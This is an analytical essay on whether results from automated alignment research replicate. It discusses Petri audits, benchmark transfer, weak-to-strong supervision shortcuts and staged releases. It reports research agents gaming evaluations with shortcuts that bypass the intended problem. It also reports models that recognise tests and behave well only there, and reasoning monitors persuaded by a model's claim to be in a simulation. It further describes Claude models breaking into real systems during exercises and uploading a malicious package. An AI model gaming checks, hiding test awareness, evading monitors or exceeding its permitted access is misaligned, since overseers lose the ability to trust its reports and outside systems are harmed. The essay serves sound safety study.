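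Chen and colleagues call Petri the test because they did not use its results to select anything. Petri is an open-source auditing tool in which one language model plays the user, invents a scenario meant to bring out an alignment failure and talks to the model being tested. A judge scores the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. The chosen methods did better than the untrained model for almost every combination of alignment failure and conversation length (one, three or five turns).

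The team then applied each chosen recipe to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The gains on the held-out benchmark persisted, and the Petri audits again mostly favoured the trained models. In four of the ten cases the larger model came from a different family. The team moved the power-seeking recipe, for example, from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to a Phi model with 14 billion. This does test the recipes, since each case needed a new training run on a new model. But the largest model had 14 billion parameters, and the benchmark questions and the judge stayed the same.

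The judge is probably the weakest part of the design. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the auditor and the judge in these audits, and the research agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. If Claude models tend to rate evasive answers as honest, the agents may favour methods that produce such answers, and the judge would then rate those answers as honest. Rerunning the audits with another company's model as the judge would test for this, and outsiders could do it because the team has published its code and benchmarks.

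Petri is no longer an independent test once agents optimise for its scores. In the experiment on Claude Opus 4.8, the agent was trying to raise the Petri score and reached 65%, so the result still needs to be replicated on a different test.

### Did the best methods stay the best?

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, the revised version of the August paper, compared audit scores along the leaderboard. For two alignment failures, they picked methods from the bottom, the lower end, the middle and the top, and gave each one 100 audits:

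| Position on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom (1st percentile) | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The audits replicate the finding that a reasonably good method helps, but not the winner's lead, because the differences between the winner and the middle method are small, and on deception the winner did slightly worse. The bottom method on deception had a positive hill-climbing score, yet it left the model significantly worse than no training.

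Chen and colleagues give several possible reasons for the plateau. Optimizing against the hill-climbing benchmarks may stop helping after a certain point, or such small models may not be able to get much safer. The gains may also continue, but too slowly to detect with four methods per failure.

Two methods can even rank in opposite orders on the hill-climbing benchmarks and in the audits. In one variant of the sweep, agents could train only methods that a judge rated as novel. On sycophancy, this variant's winner scored higher on the benchmarks than the ordinary sweep's winner but did worse in the audits, where it was barely safer than the untrained model. On power seeking, the variant's winner matched the ordinary winner on the benchmarks and was far safer in the audits.

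Transfer also depends on how many benchmarks the agents optimise. When a team of agents optimised a single prompt-injection benchmark, its winner closed 71% of the gap there. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks it closed 2% and −12%, making the model worse on the second. For the three teams that each optimised one jailbreak benchmark, the winners' average change on unseen benchmarks was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1. Fresh questions from the original benchmark would probably have confirmed most of these gains without revealing that they did not carry over to other benchmarks.

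### Weaker transfer in the April study

The April study, in which a weak teacher labels data for a stronger student, tested transfer more strictly. Wen and colleagues took two ideas that the agents had developed on pairs of chatbot replies and applied them to mathematics and coding. They allowed themselves to adjust the settings for each new dataset, but not the method. This rule was lenient because each adjustment is another chance to succeed.

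| Idea | Maths: share of the performance gap recovered | Coding: share of the performance gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second | 0.75 | below zero |

According to Anthropic's summary, the source of these figures, 0.47 on coding was still double the result of the best human-tuned method. The second idea failed on coding because it relied on the student's own untrained judgement, which was much poorer on code than on maths.

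Wen and colleagues also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and data on which chatbot replies people find helpful. The method estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong, partly from the student's own preferences, and corrects the labels before training. The best of several configurations gained 0.5 points on held-out data, which was within the noise. That gain is probably an overestimate, because it was selected as the best result.

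Wen and colleagues suspect that they ran the trial badly. They had asked the model to choose between two replies with a single letter, and the resulting preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Letting the model reason before choosing might have worked better. That is plausible, but people can find a similar explanation for almost any failed replication, and only another trial would settle it. Anthropic's summary and the full report also disagree about which idea the team tried. The summary calls it the agents' most effective method, but the full report describes one that had scored 0.78, well below the best score of 0.97.

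### Shortcuts that pass a test on new data

Researchers often check for overfitting with an out-of-distribution test, which uses data that differ from the training data in a planned way. In the April study, the maths test used problems from a competition that wasn't in the training set, and the coding test used harder problems. Some of the agents' methods passed these tests without solving the research problem.

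On maths, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually the correct one. It ignored the weak teacher and told the student to choose the most common answer. On coding, the agents worked out which solutions came from the same language model and which models' solutions were more often right. The researchers had used solutions from many different models to prevent a simpler version of this trick.

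Both shortcuts still worked on the out-of-distribution data. The new problems were harder or came from another source, but the features the shortcuts relied on hadn't changed. Correct answers probably agree with each other more often than wrong ones do on any set of maths problems.

New problems built the same way as the original dataset can't expose a shortcut that depends on how the researchers built it, just as a second cohort from the same regions can't expose confounding by population stratification. A better replication would use data that another team had built by a different process.

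The April team did the equivalent of this when it moved ideas from chat to maths and coding. It also disqualified the shortcuts it found. That required knowing how each method worked, because the scores on new data did not reveal the shortcuts.

### The outcome that nobody measures

Geneticists and web companies can measure some outcomes directly, such as height or sign-ups. For others they use substitutes, such as a short questionnaire for depression or clicks in place of sales, but they can usually check the substitute against the real outcome in at least some people. An alignment benchmark is a substitute for how a model behaves in deployment, and researchers rarely have a measurement of that behaviour to check it against.

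Every row in the table of replications at the start of this section is a test, so if training teaches a model to behave well only in situations that look like tests, the improvement will replicate with new seeds, new benchmarks and new judges. The August study tried to guard against this in its week-long sweeps by rejecting methods that made a model more likely to mention that it was being tested. That check can't catch a model that notices the test but doesn't mention it.

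Anthropic's summary of the August study lists other gaps. Some failures are so rare or new that no benchmark exists for them. The team also didn't test whether the gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, where a model learns from rewards for success.

The gap between tests and behaviour can be large. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The exercises' instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public Python repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

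Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. They had never included an exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no permitted solution. Anthropic then built a simulated version, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying these rates to the real world, and it calls the design of representative alignment tests an open research problem.

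These incidents happened in exercises where the models were told to attack a target, so they reveal little about ordinary use. They are still strong evidence that a developer's existing tests can miss a serious fault.

### Errors that reviewers miss

Bowkis and colleagues make a more general argument in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* about how automated research could mislead people even without sabotage. It has four main steps:

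1. Researchers can't put a model in a position to do serious harm and see what it does, so they study substitutes and judge how much these reveal.
2. Human judgement on such questions is often wrong in systematic ways.
3. Developers train AI agents partly on human approval. This removes the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the remaining mistakes are mostly ones that reviewers miss.
4. Most sciences eventually correct their errors through later experiments or practical failures. In alignment, the practical failure might be the release of a dangerous model.

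The agents may also make some mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

The argument applies to a sweep even without a reviewer. Picking the best of 150 scores favours methods that help, but also methods that benefit from a flaw in the scoring, so the winner is more likely than a typical method to depend on such a flaw.

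Combining results doesn't fix an error they share. Suppose ten studies test whether a new model is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden goal, and all ten are reassuring. Each study had a 90% chance of a reassuring result if the model is safe and a 30% chance if it is scheming. If the odds were even beforehand and the studies are independent, the probability that the model is scheming falls to about 1 in 59,000.

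Now suppose that all ten studies rely on the same assumption about how scheming would show up in a test, and that this assumption has a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, a scheming model passes as easily as a safe one. Ten passes therefore leave the probability of scheming at about 9%, and a hundred more studies with the same assumption would not lower it further. A study that relied on a different assumption would be far more informative.

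Chen and colleagues reply that automating research on well-measured failures is comparatively safe. The original paper said that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". The revised version drops "objective" and says that benchmarks chosen in advance decide this, rather than open-ended human judgement.

The reply is right that an agent can't use persuasion to raise its score on a fixed benchmark, and that anyone with the trained model can repeat the measurement. But people still had to decide that the benchmark measures deception. For each candidate benchmark, the August team inspected about 25 questions and 25 model answers by hand. That would catch a badly broken benchmark, but a flaw that affects 2% of the questions has a 60% chance of not appearing in a sample of 25.

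The two sides disagree less than it may seem. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* treats optimising a given measure as an early stage of automation, in which people still decide what the results mean. Chen and colleagues accept that their benchmarks are substitutes and that their results may not extend to research that is hard to check. The main point in dispute is how far a good score on a well-measured failure supports a claim about a badly measured one. The ten failures in the August study don't include scheming, so success on them is weak evidence about whether a more capable model is scheming.

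### Could a staged release measure the outcome?

A developer could give a newly trained model to a small random share of users and compare how often the old and new models misbehave in real use. This A/B test would measure outcomes, which benchmarks don't, at least for faults that happen often.

If a model gives in to users' mistaken beliefs in 1% of conversations and a new training method halves that rate, detecting the change with 80% power takes about 4,700 conversations per group. If the fault occurs in one conversation in a million, detecting the same halving takes about 47 million per group, even if the developer catches every case. A small trial that finds no failures is also weak evidence, because 100 clean audits are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3%.

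Searching that much text is feasible. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, mostly from training and testing, for more incidents like the four break-ins. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

A staged release would still have several weaknesses as a replication:

- **It compares two trained models.** Millions of users can show that one model behaves better than another, but not whether the recipe would work again with a new seed. That takes more training runs, which are very expensive at production scale.
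- **Someone has to recognise the failure.** A sign-up is easy to count, but a user who has been deceived may never find out. Automated monitors can fail too. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's claim to be in a simulation persuaded them.
- **The harm can spread beyond the trial.** The 15 systems that installed the malicious package had nothing to do with the exercise. A web company can withdraw a bad button, but a developer can't always undo what a model has done.

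Because of the last weakness, *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* doesn't rely on learning from deployment, and this objection seems right for very capable models. But for common, reversible faults such as sycophancy, made-up claims or needless refusals, a staged release is probably the best outcome check available.

It could also show which benchmarks to trust. After each release, the developer could compare the improvement predicted from a benchmark with the change in real use. This evidence would build up slowly. If the correlation between the two were 0.7 over ten releases, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.13 to 0.92, so the benchmark could be nearly useless or very good.
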